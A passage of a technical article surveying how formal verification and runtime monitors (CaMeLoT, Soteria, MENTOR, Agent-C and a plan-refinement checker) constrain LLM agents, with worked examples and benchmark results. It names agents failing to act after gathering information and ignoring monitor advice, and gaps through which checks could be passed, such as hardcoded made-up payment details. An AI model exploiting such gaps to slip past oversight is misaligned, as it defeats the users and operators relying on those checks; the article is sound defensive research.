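CaMeLoT builds a finite-state machine from the same kind of syntax tree that CaMeL's interpreter executes. Each state represents a point in the program, and each transition represents a possible next step. A tool call becomes one state, an `if` becomes a fork whose branches later merge, and a loop becomes a state from which the machine either repeats the loop or exits it.

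The transitions also record facts about the run, such as which tools the plan has called and where each value came from. Sources fall into four levels, from most to least trusted: trusted, user-supplied, untrusted, and output of the quarantined model. Values the planner writes directly into the code count as trusted, and a value computed from several others takes the level of the least trusted one. In the bill plan, the payee and the amount come from the quarantined model, so the machine marks them as tainted when they reach `pay`.

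CaMeLoT then passes the machine and the formulas to nuXmv, an existing model checker. If a formula fails, nuXmv returns a counterexample, which is a path through the plan that violates the formula. For a bill payment plan with no approval step, the counterexample would find the email, extract the payee and amount, and pay, with "approval requested" still false at the end. CaMeLoT turns the counterexample into plain-language feedback, asks the planner for a repaired plan, and checks again until a plan passes or the repair limit is reached. A plan that passes goes to CaMeL's interpreter, which still applies its own checks to each call.

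### On every path or on some path

The formulas come from computation tree logic, which treats the future as a tree of branching paths. Besides $\mathbf{AG}$ (always, on every path) and $\mathbf{AF}$ (eventually, on every path), it has $\mathbf{EF}$, which means "at some point on at least one path". Suppose the user wants the assistant to pay the bill only if it is at most 100 euros. After it has extracted the amount, the plan might end like this:

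```python
if amount <= 100:
    request_approval(payee, amount)
    pay(payee, amount)
    send_message(flatmate, "The electricity bill is paid.")
```

The machine for this plan has two paths, one through the branch and one past it.

| Formula | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{AG}(\mathit{call\_pay} \rightarrow \mathit{approval\_called})$ | No payment without an earlier request for approval | Holds |
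| $\mathbf{AG}(\mathit{call\_pay} \rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\mathit{call\_send}))$ | Every payment leads to a message | Holds |
| $\mathbf{EF}(\mathit{call\_pay})$ | Some path contains a payment | Holds |
| $\mathbf{AF}(\mathit{call\_pay})$ | Every path contains a payment | Fails on the path past the branch |

Research on automated planning has long drawn the same distinction. *The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) calls a plan weak if it reaches its goal on some path and strong if it does so on every path. For an unconditional request such as "pay the bill", only $\mathbf{AF}$ comes close to what the user wants.

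$\mathbf{AF}$ is too strong for a conditional request, so Nikolaou and colleagues use $\mathbf{EF}$ instead. One of their test requests is to look through recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. The formula requires that a password change remin possible after the agent fetches the transactions. But CaMeLoT's machine omits branch conditions and treats both branches as always possible. CaMeLoT therefore accepts a plan that changes the password only when *nothing* looks suspicious, and one that changes it only under a condition that can never be true.

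This weakness affects only $\mathbf{EF}$. Leaving out conditions gives the machine every path through the code, plus some that no run could follow. A formula that holds on every path in the machine therefore holds on every path through the code, but if it holds on just one path, that path may be one that no run could follow.

### Seven faulty plans

To test requirements that CaMeL's call-by-call policies can't express, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan for the security operations centre. The plan fetches an alert, checks the sender's reputation, scans the attachments, confirms the affected host, opens an incident ticket, requests approval, isolates the host and resolves the ticket. They then wrote seven rules and, for each rule, a variant of the plan that breaks it.

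| Rule | Faulty plan |
|---|---|
| Confirm the host before isolating it | Isolates first |
| Request approval before drastic actions | Isolates without a request |
| Isolation must happen | Never isolates the host |
| Every ticket ends up resolved or escalated | Leaves the ticket open |
| No isolation directly after the attachment scan | Isolates directly after the scan |
| Open a ticket before drastic actions | Acts before there is a ticket |
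| Never block an address from an untrusted source | Blocks an address that the quarantined model supplied |

CaMeLoT rejected all seven faulty plans, while the comparison system, a simplified CaMeL that only tracked tainted values, rejected only the last. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond CaMeL and expected this result. The test is good evidence that temporal formulas can express missing steps and that the translation works on straight sequences of about eight calls. It provides little evidence of how often real planners make these mistakes.

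In a smaller follow-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans itself. Each of the four tests used one request meant to produce a good plan and another meant to produce a bad one. In one request for a bad plan, the user said that time was short and told the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT rejected all four bad plans, including one that never isolated the host and one that left the ticket open for the day shift.

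Two of the rules give wrong results because of how they are worded. "Isolation must happen" is $\mathbf{AF}(\mathit{call\_isolate\_host})$, so it would reject a plan that investigates first and isolates the host only if the alert is real, even though the scenario allows the agent to close a case as a false alarm. The approval rule is too loose because it checks only whether the plan has *requested* approval. The safe plan requests approval and isolates the host on the next line without checking the answer. If the team refuses and the approval tool doesn't stop the run, the plan isolates the host anyway and still satisfies the rule.

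Nikolaou and colleagues also reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo's tools as checks that can be made before execution. The other six depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. On the same benchmark, their system and CaMeL mostly allowed and blocked the same plans, but for 22 of the 97 user tasks both allowed a plan that did not do what the user had asked. The formulas in that comparison copied CaMeL's security policies and contained no requirements about the task.

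### What a proof of AF(call_pay) leaves open

Suppose CaMeLoT has proved $\mathbf{AF}(\mathit{call\_pay})$ for the electricity bill. Every path through the machine then contains the call to `pay`. The electricity company could still go unpaid in several ways.

CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes and checks only that the plan reaches the call, so the bank may still reject the transfer. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest describing what each tool requires and guarantees, but leave this to future work.

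The call may also have the wrong arguments, because the machine contains the source of each value but not the value itself. One of the example policies in the CaMeLoT paper forbids any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted. Like the stricter FIDES policy, it rules out the honest plan for the bill, so CaMeLoT would return the plan to the planner for repair. If the planner made up an account number and an amount and wrote them into the code, the plan would satisfy both the policy and $\mathbf{AF}(\mathit{call\_pay})$, because values written into the code count as trusted. Nikolaou and colleagues report no such case, but the checks they describe would not catch it.

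Finally, the run may stop before the payment, or CaMeL may refuse the payment itself. Nikolaou and colleagues state that CaMeL can still reject a plan that CaMeLoT has accepted, for instance because the plan would send a file to someone who isn't allowed to read it. If CaMeL denies an earlier call, or an earlier tool crashes, the program stops before it reaches `pay`. The machine has no transition for either event. The proof therefore covers every path through the code but assumes that each call before the payment succeeds, which a guarantee of completion would have to prove too.

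### Loops and fairness

Loops cause a different problem. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay every bill in her inbox and then message her flatmate. The plan loops over the bills and then sends the message. In the machine, the loop is a free choice between another round and the exit, so one possible path repeats the loop forever. The program never finishes on that path, so $\mathbf{AF}(\mathit{done})$ is false, even though the real loop goes through a finite list of emails and stops.

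The standard remedy in model checking is a fairness constraint, which restricts the check to paths on which some condition is true infinitely often. For the bills, the condition could be that the program is outside the loop, which excludes the path that stays inside forever. The modeller has to declare the constraint. *NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial*, the guide to nuXmv's predecessor by Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, notes that without one, nothing forces a system ever to choose a particular process that it could run.

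Nikolaou and colleagues list $\mathbf{AF}(\mathit{done})$ as their termination formula but don't mention fairness, and their safe plan for the operations centre has no loop. If CaMeLoT works as they describe, the formula fails for every plan with a loop. That would be a false alarm, which they accept in general to keep the machine simple. If the software adds a fairness constraint, every proof about a plan with a loop depends on it. The constraint would be reasonable because CaMeL's version of Python excludes arbitrary `while` loops, and a loop over a finite list ends as long as each call inside it returns.

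Retries are harder to justify because no finite list limits them. Pistore and Vardi discuss a robot that tries to pick up an object until it succeeds. No strong plan exists if the object can slip every time, and a weak plan is too unreliable. The compromise is a strong cyclic plan, in which every partial run can still continue to the goal. This is roughly $\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}(\mathit{done})$ in the notation above. For goals of the form "eventually reach this state", they show that weak, strong and strong cyclic are the only three strengths. They describe the strong cyclic case as a game in which a hostile player picks the outcomes of the actions for some finite time, and then a friendly player takes over and must be able to reach the goal.

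*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) sets out the fairness assumption under which a strong cyclic plan reaches its goal. The assumption is that if the agent keeps taking the same action in the same state, each possible outcome eventually occurs. This is plausible for a bank server with occasional outages, but it is a poor assumption about an inbox. If the plan is to check for a corrected bill until one arrives, the outcome depends on whoever sends the emails, and an attacker can make sure the bill never arrives. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) lets the modeller declare fairness for some actions and not for others, which an agent with both kinds of tool would need.

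### Soteria's contracts and guards

Soteria includes much of what CaMeLoT leaves out, namely the conditions on branches and the effects of tools. Its planner, a language model, uses a small purpose-built language to write the graphs of states and guarded transitions described earlier. Every tool has a contract with a precondition $P$, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition $Q$, which describes what the tool guarantees about the result. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number.

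With contracts, the verifier can work out what the agent will know at each point. It starts from the plan's inputs and carries a formula $\Sigma$, the symbolic state, along each transition. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with guard $g$,

$$\Sigma_{s \to s'}(s') = \delta\bigl(\Sigma(s) \wedge g\bigr)$$

where $\delta$ adds whatever the action on that transition establishes. For a tool call, this is the tool's postcondition. If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or".

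He and colleagues illustrate the checks with an airline customer who wants to cancel a reservation. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent must first verify that the customer has not already flown any of the flights. The planner produces this plan:

1. `LOOKUP`: fetch the reservation.
2. `CHECK_AGE`: compute the hours since booking, $h$.
3. `CHECK_RULES`: if $h \le 24$, go to `DO_CANCEL`, otherwise go to `NOT_PERMITTED`.
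4. `DO_CANCEL`: cancel the reservation and go to `DONE`.

`DONE` is an accepting state and `NOT_PERMITTED` a halting one. When the plan reaches `CHECK_RULES`, it has made two tool calls, so the symbolic state there combines their postconditions:

$$\Sigma(\mathtt{CHECK\_RULES}) = Q_{\mathit{lookup}} \wedge Q_{\mathit{hours}}$$

The progress check has two parts. Reachability requires that some values make this formula true:

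$$\exists\, \mathit{resv}, h:\; Q_{\mathit{lookup}} \wedge Q_{\mathit{hours}}$$

If the planner had added a state for bookings with a negative age, and the contract guaranteed $h \ge 0$, then no values could lead there, and the verifier would reject the plan for containing a dead branch. Guard feasibility requires that some transition is always open:

$$Q_{\mathit{lookup}} \wedge Q_{\mathit{hours}} \;\Rightarrow\; (h \le 24 \,\vee\, h > 24)$$

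This is true for every number $h$, so the plan passes the progress check.

The verifier must also show that each call meets its tool's precondition. For the cancellation, it has to prove

$$Q_{\mathit{lookup}} \wedge Q_{\mathit{hours}} \wedge h \le 24 \;\Rightarrow\; P_{\mathit{cancel}}$$

The plan fails on the third check, policy compliance. The rule about flown flights has the form

$$\forall c \in \mathit{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \mathit{NoFlown}:\; c' \prec c \,\wedge\, \mathit{rid}(c') = \mathit{rid}(c) \,\wedge\, \mathit{result}(c') = \mathit{true}$$

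where $c' \prec c$ means that $c'$ happened earlier and $\mathit{rid}$ is the reservation number. To evaluate such rules before anything has run, the verifier keeps an imaginary log of the calls along each path, with their order, inputs and results, and a record of which results each variable depends on. It tests the rule wherever the plan can end. At `DONE`, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so the rule is false there.

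Soteria expresses all three checks as conditions for Dafny, an automatic program verifier. When Dafny can't prove one, the planner gets a diagnosis and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. The repaired plan checks for flown flights right after the lookup. If no attempt passes every check, Soteria's default mode runs the best partly verified plan and relies on its runtime monitor, which blocks any call that would break a rule.

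### Whether a verified plan finishes

A plan can pass the progress check and still loop forever. For example, one state might query the bank to see whether a payment has cleared, and a second might return to the first if the answer is "pending" and otherwise move on. Both states are reachable and one of the guards is true whatever the answer, so the plan passes both parts of the check even if the answer is always "pending".

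He and colleagues rule this out separately by rejecting every plan that contains a cycle. Together, acyclicity and guard feasibility guarantee termination. The plan has finitely many states, never revisits one, and never gets stuck, so it reaches an accepting or halting state as long as every tool returns and behaves as its contract describes. Soteria therefore needs no fairness assumption to guarantee termination, but its plans cannot retry.

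Retries become possible again when the plan runs. In the default mode, the executor is a language model that receives the plan as a list of remaining steps and may ignore them as long as the monitor permits its calls. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the plan's own calls. Even there, a refused call or a network timeout leaves the executor at the same step, free to try again, and the published rules don't limit the number of attempts. (The experiments stop each task after 100 steps.) A proof that the run ends would need an assumption like the one *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) describes for distributed systems, where an action that stays possible must eventually happen. For Soteria, that would mean assuming that the language model eventually proposes the permitted call and that the airline's server eventually answers.

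Guaranteed termination doesn't determine which outcome the customer gets. If she booked 26 hours ago, the example plan halts at `NOT_PERMITTED` and leaves her reservation unchanged, which is the right outcome under the simplified policy. A larger plan can respond to this halt by passing her to a human. But if the planner had written $h \le 2$ instead of $h \le 24$, the agent would turn away most of the customers who are entitled to cancel. The plan would still pass the progress check, and it would still comply with the policy, which limits when the agent may cancel but never requires it to. The plan's own contract would expose the mistake if it said "unchanged only if the booking is more than 24 hours old", but not if it said "cancelled or unchanged".

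The same is true of the rules in Soteria's experiments. All 98 begin with "for every call of this kind", so a run with no tool calls satisfies them all. Some rules do require a future action, such as reading a file back after writing it, but none requires the agent to write the file. He et al. use their separate utility predicate to score finished runs, not to verify plans.

The Soteria paper also does not discuss attackers or prompt injection. Its monitor would block a forbidden call whatever caused the model to propose it, so the rules about permitted calls should still hold after an injection. But the paper describes no quarantined model or labels for untrusted text, and a forged bill would satisfy a rule that the amount must come from a bill. Soteria is a method for getting agents to follow procedures, and anyone who also wanted CaMeL's protection would have to add it.

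### The 207-task evaluation

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks. Of these, 164 are airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer who talks to the agent. The other 43 were selected from the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, terminals and documents. The researchers compared Soteria with an agent without guardrails; NeMo Guardrails, which uses a second model to judge each call; and AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, two monitors that check calls against written rules or contracts. A run counted as a success if it completed the task and broke none of the 98 rules. The table gives the success rate of the best comparison system, followed by Soteria's, in per cent.

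| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114) | Toolathlon (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

Soteria broke no rules in any of these runs, whereas every comparison system broke some. This result is less impressive because Soteria's monitor blocks calls using the same rules that the score uses. The researchers also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The monitor cannot force the agent to take a required action, such as reading back a file, so it does not guarantee that the agent will always follow rules of that kind, even though it did in these runs.

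The retail results for Opus 4.6 are the best evidence that a plan helps an agent finish its task. Without guardrails, the model often collected all the information it needed and then didn't act. In one task, it made eleven lookups for a customer who wanted to exchange an item, then transferred her to a human. Overall, it made the expected change in 57% of the tasks that called for one. It did so in 100% of them with Soteria's plans, which specify the change and when to make it.

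Soteria's results are less favourable on Toolathlon. If rule violations are ignored, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without guardrails and 18.6% with Soteria, while Haiku 4.5 fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. Many of the unguarded runs that completed the task were not counted as successes because they broke procedural rules, such as listing a directory before writing to it. A user who cares more about the finished file than the procedure would have been better off without Soteria on these tasks. He and colleagues conclude that safety and utility need not be traded off, which fits the customer service results better than the Toolathlon results.

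Soteria's lead is also uncertain where the gaps are smallest. The researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, but allowed only three planning retries to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria often uses more computation than its rivals because it writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation. With Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 80 cents using Soteria and 32 cents using the unguarded agent. Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent on Toolathlon, where one plan per task is enough.

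The verifier works well on plans of this size, especially when the planner can build them from smaller plans that have already passed, such as a standard refund procedure. With these sub-plans, the median airline plan shrank from 11 states to 8, and 65 of 68 plans passed every check within the eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 without them. However, in their survey, Dantas and colleagues found no study that had applied model checking to realistic long tasks, where a plan may contain hundreds of actions.

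It is harder to say how much the proof contributes to completion. He et al. added Soteria's components one at a time and measured the success rate on the airline tasks after each addition.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 32% |
| With verification | 46% | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 50% | 38% |
| With the runtime monitor | 60% | 62% |

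Verification added one successful task with one model and none with the other. If we again ignore whether the agent followed the rules, the number of completed tasks rose by one with GPT-5.4-mini and fell by one with Gemini 3 Flash. The largest improvement came from the monitor, which acts only while the agent is running. Verification may still have contributed to that improvement, because the executor looks to the plan for another way forward when a call is blocked, and a sound plan should guide it better than a faulty one. Checking this would require running the monitor with unverified plans, which the researchers did not do.

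## Third view: keep completion reachable while the agent runs

A plan that passed every check in advance can still turn out wrong once data arrives. The electricity company's email may contain a link instead of an amount, or the bank's server may be down. A planner can write branches for some of these cases, but rarely for everything that comes up in a long task. Zhu and Wang point out that agents on such tasks often change their plans after an observation, a failure or a handover to another agent. A proof about the old plan does not cover the new one, so on this view the checks have to continue while the agent runs.

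An agent also needs a way to continue after a refusal. Soteria's agent can look in its plan for another way forward, but most agents have only the refusal message. Anand and colleagues tested a travel task in which the user asks for business class on a short flight. The company's rules forbid this without an urgent reason, so the agent should book economy. A monitor with rules written in AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight. In another task, DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge each call, blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups. It gave a reason each time, but the reasons were based on a misreading of the rules, so the agent had no way to comply.

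### The bill as a game

Anand and colleagues built MENTOR, a monitor for agents that follow a written manual, such as a company's travel rules. A language model translates the manual into temporal logic, and MENTOR turns the formulas into a two-player game. The agent chooses a tool call, and the environment, meaning the tools and everyone behind them, chooses the result. Each position records the requirements that the rest of the run must meet. The agent ends the run with a special call, `done`, which wins the game only if no duty is open. An open duty is something the rules require that has not happened yet.

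For the electricity bill, suppose the agent can ask the user for approval, pay, send the message to the flatmate, or call `done`. There are three rules:

$$\neg\mathit{pay}\;\mathbf{W}\;\mathit{approved} \qquad\quad \mathbf{G}(\mathit{send} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\mathit{pay}) \qquad\quad \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{paid} \,\wedge\, \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{send}$$

The operator $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until", so the first rule forbids payments until the user approves, and forever if she never does. The second forbids payments after the message, which is supposed to be the last step. The third gives the bank a duty to confirm a payment and the agent a duty to send the message. To keep the game small, we assume that messages always arrive.

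MENTOR computes a *strategy template*, which marks two kinds of call at each position. An unsafe call breaks a rule, either immediately or unavoidably later. A progressing call brings the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty. The agent may make any call that is not unsafe, whether or not it is progressing. Worked out by hand, the template for the bill is:

| Position | `ask` | `pay` | `send` | `done` |
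|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | progressing | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Approved | allowed | progressing | unsafe | unsafe |
| Paid | allowed | allowed | progressing | unsafe |
| Paid and sent | allowed | unsafe | allowed | progressing |

The entry for `send` at the start shows why the game is useful. Sending the message first breaks no rule at that moment, but the agent is not allowed to pay afterwards, so it can never fulfil the duty to pay. A monitor that checks only whether a call breaks a rule now would allow the message and leave the agent stuck.

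However, the template can't make up for a missing rule. None of the three rules forbids paying twice, so the template still allows `pay` after the bank has confirmed the payment.

### An environment that always refuses

In game theory, a winning strategy has to work whatever the opponent does. We can find the positions from which the agent has one by working backwards from the end. If the agent has paid and sent the message, it wins by calling `done`. If it has only paid, it sends the message and then calls `done`. But if it has only the approval, it must call `pay`, and the environment determines the result. A bank that rejects every payment keeps the agent in that position forever. The agent therefore has no winning strategy before the bank confirms the payment.

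Anand and colleagues use a weaker standard, under which a tool call is safe if a compliant, complete trace still exists after it. All four positions in the table meet this standard, since some series of results leads from each to a successful `done`. In the notation used for strong cyclic plans, the game satisfies $\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}(\mathit{done})$. As with those plans, this guarantees completion only if the environment is fair, which here means that the bank eventually confirms a payment if the agent keeps trying. The MENTOR paper states no such assumption and has no theorem about completion. It specifies only that a failed call does not fulfil a duty.

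Suppose a fourth rule makes a refusal final by forbidding the agent to ask the user again after she has said no. Asking once is still safe by the weaker standard, because she might say yes. If she says no, the agent can't fulfil the duty to pay, and MENTOR blocks `done` because that duty is still open. The rules can avoid this with an explicit waiver, such as $\mathbf{F}(\mathit{paid} \vee \mathit{refused})$. The agent may then stop after a refusal, which is what the user would want, but the formula no longer requires payment.

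MENTOR also keeps `done` reachable in a cruder way. In the tests on MANTRA, one of the paper's benchmarks, it stopped blocking `done` after 25 tool calls, even if duties were still open. Up to that limit, a successful `done` means that the agent has fulfilled every duty in the formula, which is partial correctness with the formula as the goal predicate. After the limit, `done` gives no information about whether the agent has completed the task.

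### Advice and pressure

When the agent proposes a call, MENTOR looks it up in the template, then checks its arguments with Z3, an automatic solver. If it blocks the call, it returns the relevant sentence from the manual and suggests another call, either a missing earlier step or the same call with corrected arguments, such as economy instead of business class. If it allows the call but duties remain open, it adds a reminder to the result. The template works with fixed symbols, so another language model, the labeler, has to translate free text into them. The claim about `done` therefore also depends on the labeler interpreting the tools' answers correctly.

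Advice helps only if the agent follows it. In one MANTRA task, the agent had to check which foods were in stock, then give a suitable one to a patient with low magnesium. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, tried to give the patient milk without checking. MENTOR blocked the call and suggested the stock check. The model made other calls, repeated the blocked one and never treated the patient.

For models whose word-by-word probabilities are accessible, MENTOR can apply more pressure. Models write text in small units called tokens. MENTOR sets the probability of a token to zero if it can lead only to unsafe tools, and raises the probability of tokens that belong to a progressing call:

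$$\tilde p(\tau) \;\propto\; p(\tau) + \eta\, b_\tau$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the token's original probability, $\eta$ was 0.5 in the experiments, and $b_\tau$ is a counter that starts at 1 and rises each step the agent does not make the call. With this pressure, the same model checked the stock and treated the patient.

Anand and colleagues do not discuss this, but the formula implies that an agent that keeps writing tool calls will almost surely choose the progressing tool eventually, at least if the tool's name is a single token. If only one token gets the bonus, its new probability is at least $\eta b_\tau/(1+\eta b_\tau)$, which is one third when the counter is 1, two thirds when it is 4, and approaches 1 if the counter keeps rising. In effect, MENTOR enforces fairness on the agent, but it has no comparable influence on the bank.

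### Compliance and completion in MENTOR's tests

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and report the probability that all five runs succeed. The benchmarks check for both required and forbidden calls, so a successful run must complete the task and comply with the rules. The table shows the percentage results on MANTRA without a monitor and with MENTOR's advice.

| MANTRA domain | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
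|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 → 77 | 64 → 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 → 63 | 58 → 72 |
| Retail | 21 → 40 | 23 → 26 |
| Airline | 34 → 61 | 55 → 64 |

The gains were larger on AgentOrca, a benchmark with banking and healthcare tasks, especially for weaker models. Qwen3-8B rose from 37% to 80% in banking and from 23% to 92% in healthcare. The stronger Qwen3.6-27B rose from 82% to 90% in banking and from 87% to 92% in healthcare. Advice also worked better on AgentOrca than changing token probabilities for all four models tested. On MANTRA, however, Llama 3.1 needed the token changes, which raised its score from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

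Part of the improvement is in consistency. In the airline domain, Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 67% of single runs both with and without MENTOR, but with MENTOR it more often succeeded in all five runs of a task. The share of airline tasks with at least one successful run fell from 75% to 70%, which is within the margin of error. In retail, that share rose from 42% to 60%, so MENTOR seems to have let the agent complete tasks there that it couldn't before.

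Anand and colleagues left a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, out of their main results because its scorer ignores the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-intake tasks, 68% of the Qwen3 runs scored as successful without a monitor had registered patients with details that did not match the earlier lookups. They also say that MENTOR is unsuitable for tasks that require the agent to talk to people, since it checks only tool calls. In the bill game, the user's approval therefore had to come from a tool result.

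### Agent-C and its two endings

MENTOR advises the agent after it has proposed a bad call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which discards such a call while the model is still producing it and has the model generate another.

Agent-C's rules can require, for instance, that one call come before another or that a call eventually follow. In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a digital camera. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. The model first generates a call to fetch the order details. Agent-C adds this call to the trace so far and uses a solver to check whether the result is consistent with the rules. It isn't, so Agent-C discards the call, penalizes it, and samples again. The model then generates a call that checks the customer's identity.

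With open models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the tool's name or of a single argument. Commercial providers don't give access to all of a model's token probabilities, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again for the whole call, which uses more tokens.

Agent-C limits the number of attempts at each step. If they run out, it makes a harmless call to a tool named `emit_error`, which records the likely reasons for the failure in the model's prompt. The run then continues, and the model can try something else. Agent-C's transition rules don't limit how often this can happen, so they don't guarantee that a run ends.

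When the model stops calling tools and writes a final answer, Agent-C checks whether the whole trace satisfies the rules. If it does, the run ends safely. If a required call may be missing, the run still ends, but with an error. If an agent opened a file and never closed it, MENTOR would block `done`, while Agent-C would record an error and let the agent stop.

Kamath and colleagues claim that Agent-C is guaranteed to enforce its specification with both open and commercial models. The algorithm guarantees this for calls that reach a tool, provided that the solver and the information about the tools' state are correct. Required calls are guaranteed to have happened only if the run has a safe ending. Neither guarantee implies that the model will find a compliant call, or that the specification contains everything the customer asked for.

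On τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, every run with Agent-C complied with the rules. Utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. With the open model Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, it was 53.3%, compared with 25.5% for the unrestricted agent and 37.4% with AgentSpec. However, Kamath and colleagues count a task towards utility only if the agent also followed the policy, so some of the gain may come from tasks that the unrestricted agent finished while breaking a rule. With Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of the tasks still failed, although every call was compliant.

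### When a change of plan refines the task

MENTOR and Agent-C check individual calls. Zhu and Wang's system also checks the subgoals an agent creates. The user, or a service she trusts, first approves a structured contract for the whole task. It contains the permitted traces $L_C$, the forbidden states $B_C$, a goal predicate $Q_C$, resource limits and a list of obligations. To add, replace or delegate a subgoal, the agent must submit it with every sequence of actions it could lead to.

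In Zhu and Wang's main example, an agent is diagnosing a failed software deployment. It may select a version that nobody has reviewed, record a review, and route production traffic to the selected version. But it must never send production traffic to an unreviewed version. Suppose it has already selected one, so the trace so far is $t = \langle\mathit{select}\rangle$. What the contract still permits is called the residual:

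$$t^{-1}L_C = \{\,u \mid tu \in L_C\,\}$$

"Review, then route" belongs to the residual, but "route" on its own does not. If $K_p$ is the set of continuations already approved for the parent goal, a new subgoal with continuations $K_\Delta$ must satisfy

$$K_\Delta \subseteq K_p \cap t^{-1}L_C$$

To *refine* the task, a change of plan may narrow what the agent can do but never widen it. If the agent now replaces its plan with "route the traffic and see whether production responds", the checker rejects the change before any traffic moves. A list of permitted tools would not catch this change, because routing is on the list in both cases.

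The checker also makes sure that the new subgoal stays within the resource limits and drops no obligation, and that its success would count as success for the parent goal. It then returns one of four decisions: allow, deny, indeterminate (it cannot decide), or reauthorize (the policy or the relevant facts have changed since the last approval). The agent may proceed only if the decision is "allow".

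### The two theorems

Zhu and Wang's first theorem guarantees safety under eight assumptions. The trace always stays within $L_C$, no action that the monitor permits can lead to a state in $B_C$, and the agent can't exceed its resource limits or discard an open obligation. The proof is by induction over the run. The initial goal is safe, a change of plan can only narrow the set of continuations, and each action leaves a safe residual.

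The second theorem, about success, is the partial-correctness guarantee described earlier. Once all subgoals have closed with valid evidence and no obligation is open, it reads

$$\text{the top-level goal closes in } s \;\Rightarrow\; Q_C(s)$$

The main reason is the check that a subgoal's success counts as success for its parent. The graph of goals is finite and has no cycles, so this check can be applied from the bottom to the top.

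Both theorems rest on the same eight assumptions:

1. Every protected action goes through the monitor.
2. The action that the monitor checks is the action that takes place.
3. The model of the tools covers everything they may do.
4. The continuations listed for a subgoal include everything to which it could lead.
5. The checker applies its conditions correctly.
6. Changes of plan, changes of policy and actions all happen in a single agreed order.
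7. The initial goal matches the contract and is safe.
8. Only one person's authority is involved.

The third is the hardest to justify for a service such as a bank. If a transfer can partly complete and the model omits this possibility, the agent might close the goal in a state that the model describes wrongly.

The success theorem applies only if the top-level goal closes, so it does not guarantee that the agent terminates, finds a plan, or can still finish after an accepted change. The conditions restrict every continuation of a subgoal, so a subgoal with fewer continuations passes more easily, and no condition explicitly requires that at least one continuation still completes the task. The reference implementation does better because it stores each subgoal as a list of complete action sequences, so an accepted subgoal with a non-empty list has at least one way to finish, according to the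 model.

A separate result comes closer to keeping completion possible. If everything in the model is finite, the exact checker always terminates and allows every change that meets the conditions. This is transparency applied to changes of plan instead of individual calls. When subgoals run side by side, the checker lists every possible order of their actions, which takes a lot of computation. Two subgoals with five distinct actions each can interleave in 252 ways, just within the implementation's limit of 256. With six actions each, they can interleave in 924 ways, so the checker returns "indeterminate" and blocks the plan even if it is harmless.

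### The 48 matched pairs

To test the system, Zhu and Wang wrote 48 workflows, each in a benign version and a drifted version that goes beyond the approved task. All 48 benign versions finished. The checker denied 43 of the drifted versions and sent 5 back for reauthorization, so none finished or reached a forbidden state. In 38 cases, the checker denied the workflow before the agent had taken any protected action.

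All five simpler controls, including a plain list of permitted actions, also completed the 48 benign cases, so those cases do not distinguish the approaches. The list let 33 of the drifted cases reach a forbidden state. The strongest alternative, which checks the whole proposed trace together with the history, let none reach a forbidden state, but it allowed 11 drifted cases that exceeded resource limits, relied on outdated approvals or lacked evidence about how subgoals fit together.

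The benign result shows that the checker doesn't block valid plans in these examples. It doesn't show how often agents complete their tasks, because the plans were scripted and no language model took part. After a denial, an agent's planner has to find an acceptable alternative, and the study did not measure whether it can. Zhu and Wang also concede that for small plans it may be best to verify the whole plan again after every change. A checker like CaMeLoT's could do that.

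### PRUDENTIA: a planner that knows the rules

The designs so far deal with bad proposals after the model has started making them. A planner that knew the rules might make fewer. Costa and colleagues suggested this when examining the tasks FIDES had failed. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built such a planner, PRUDENTIA, on top of FIDES in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

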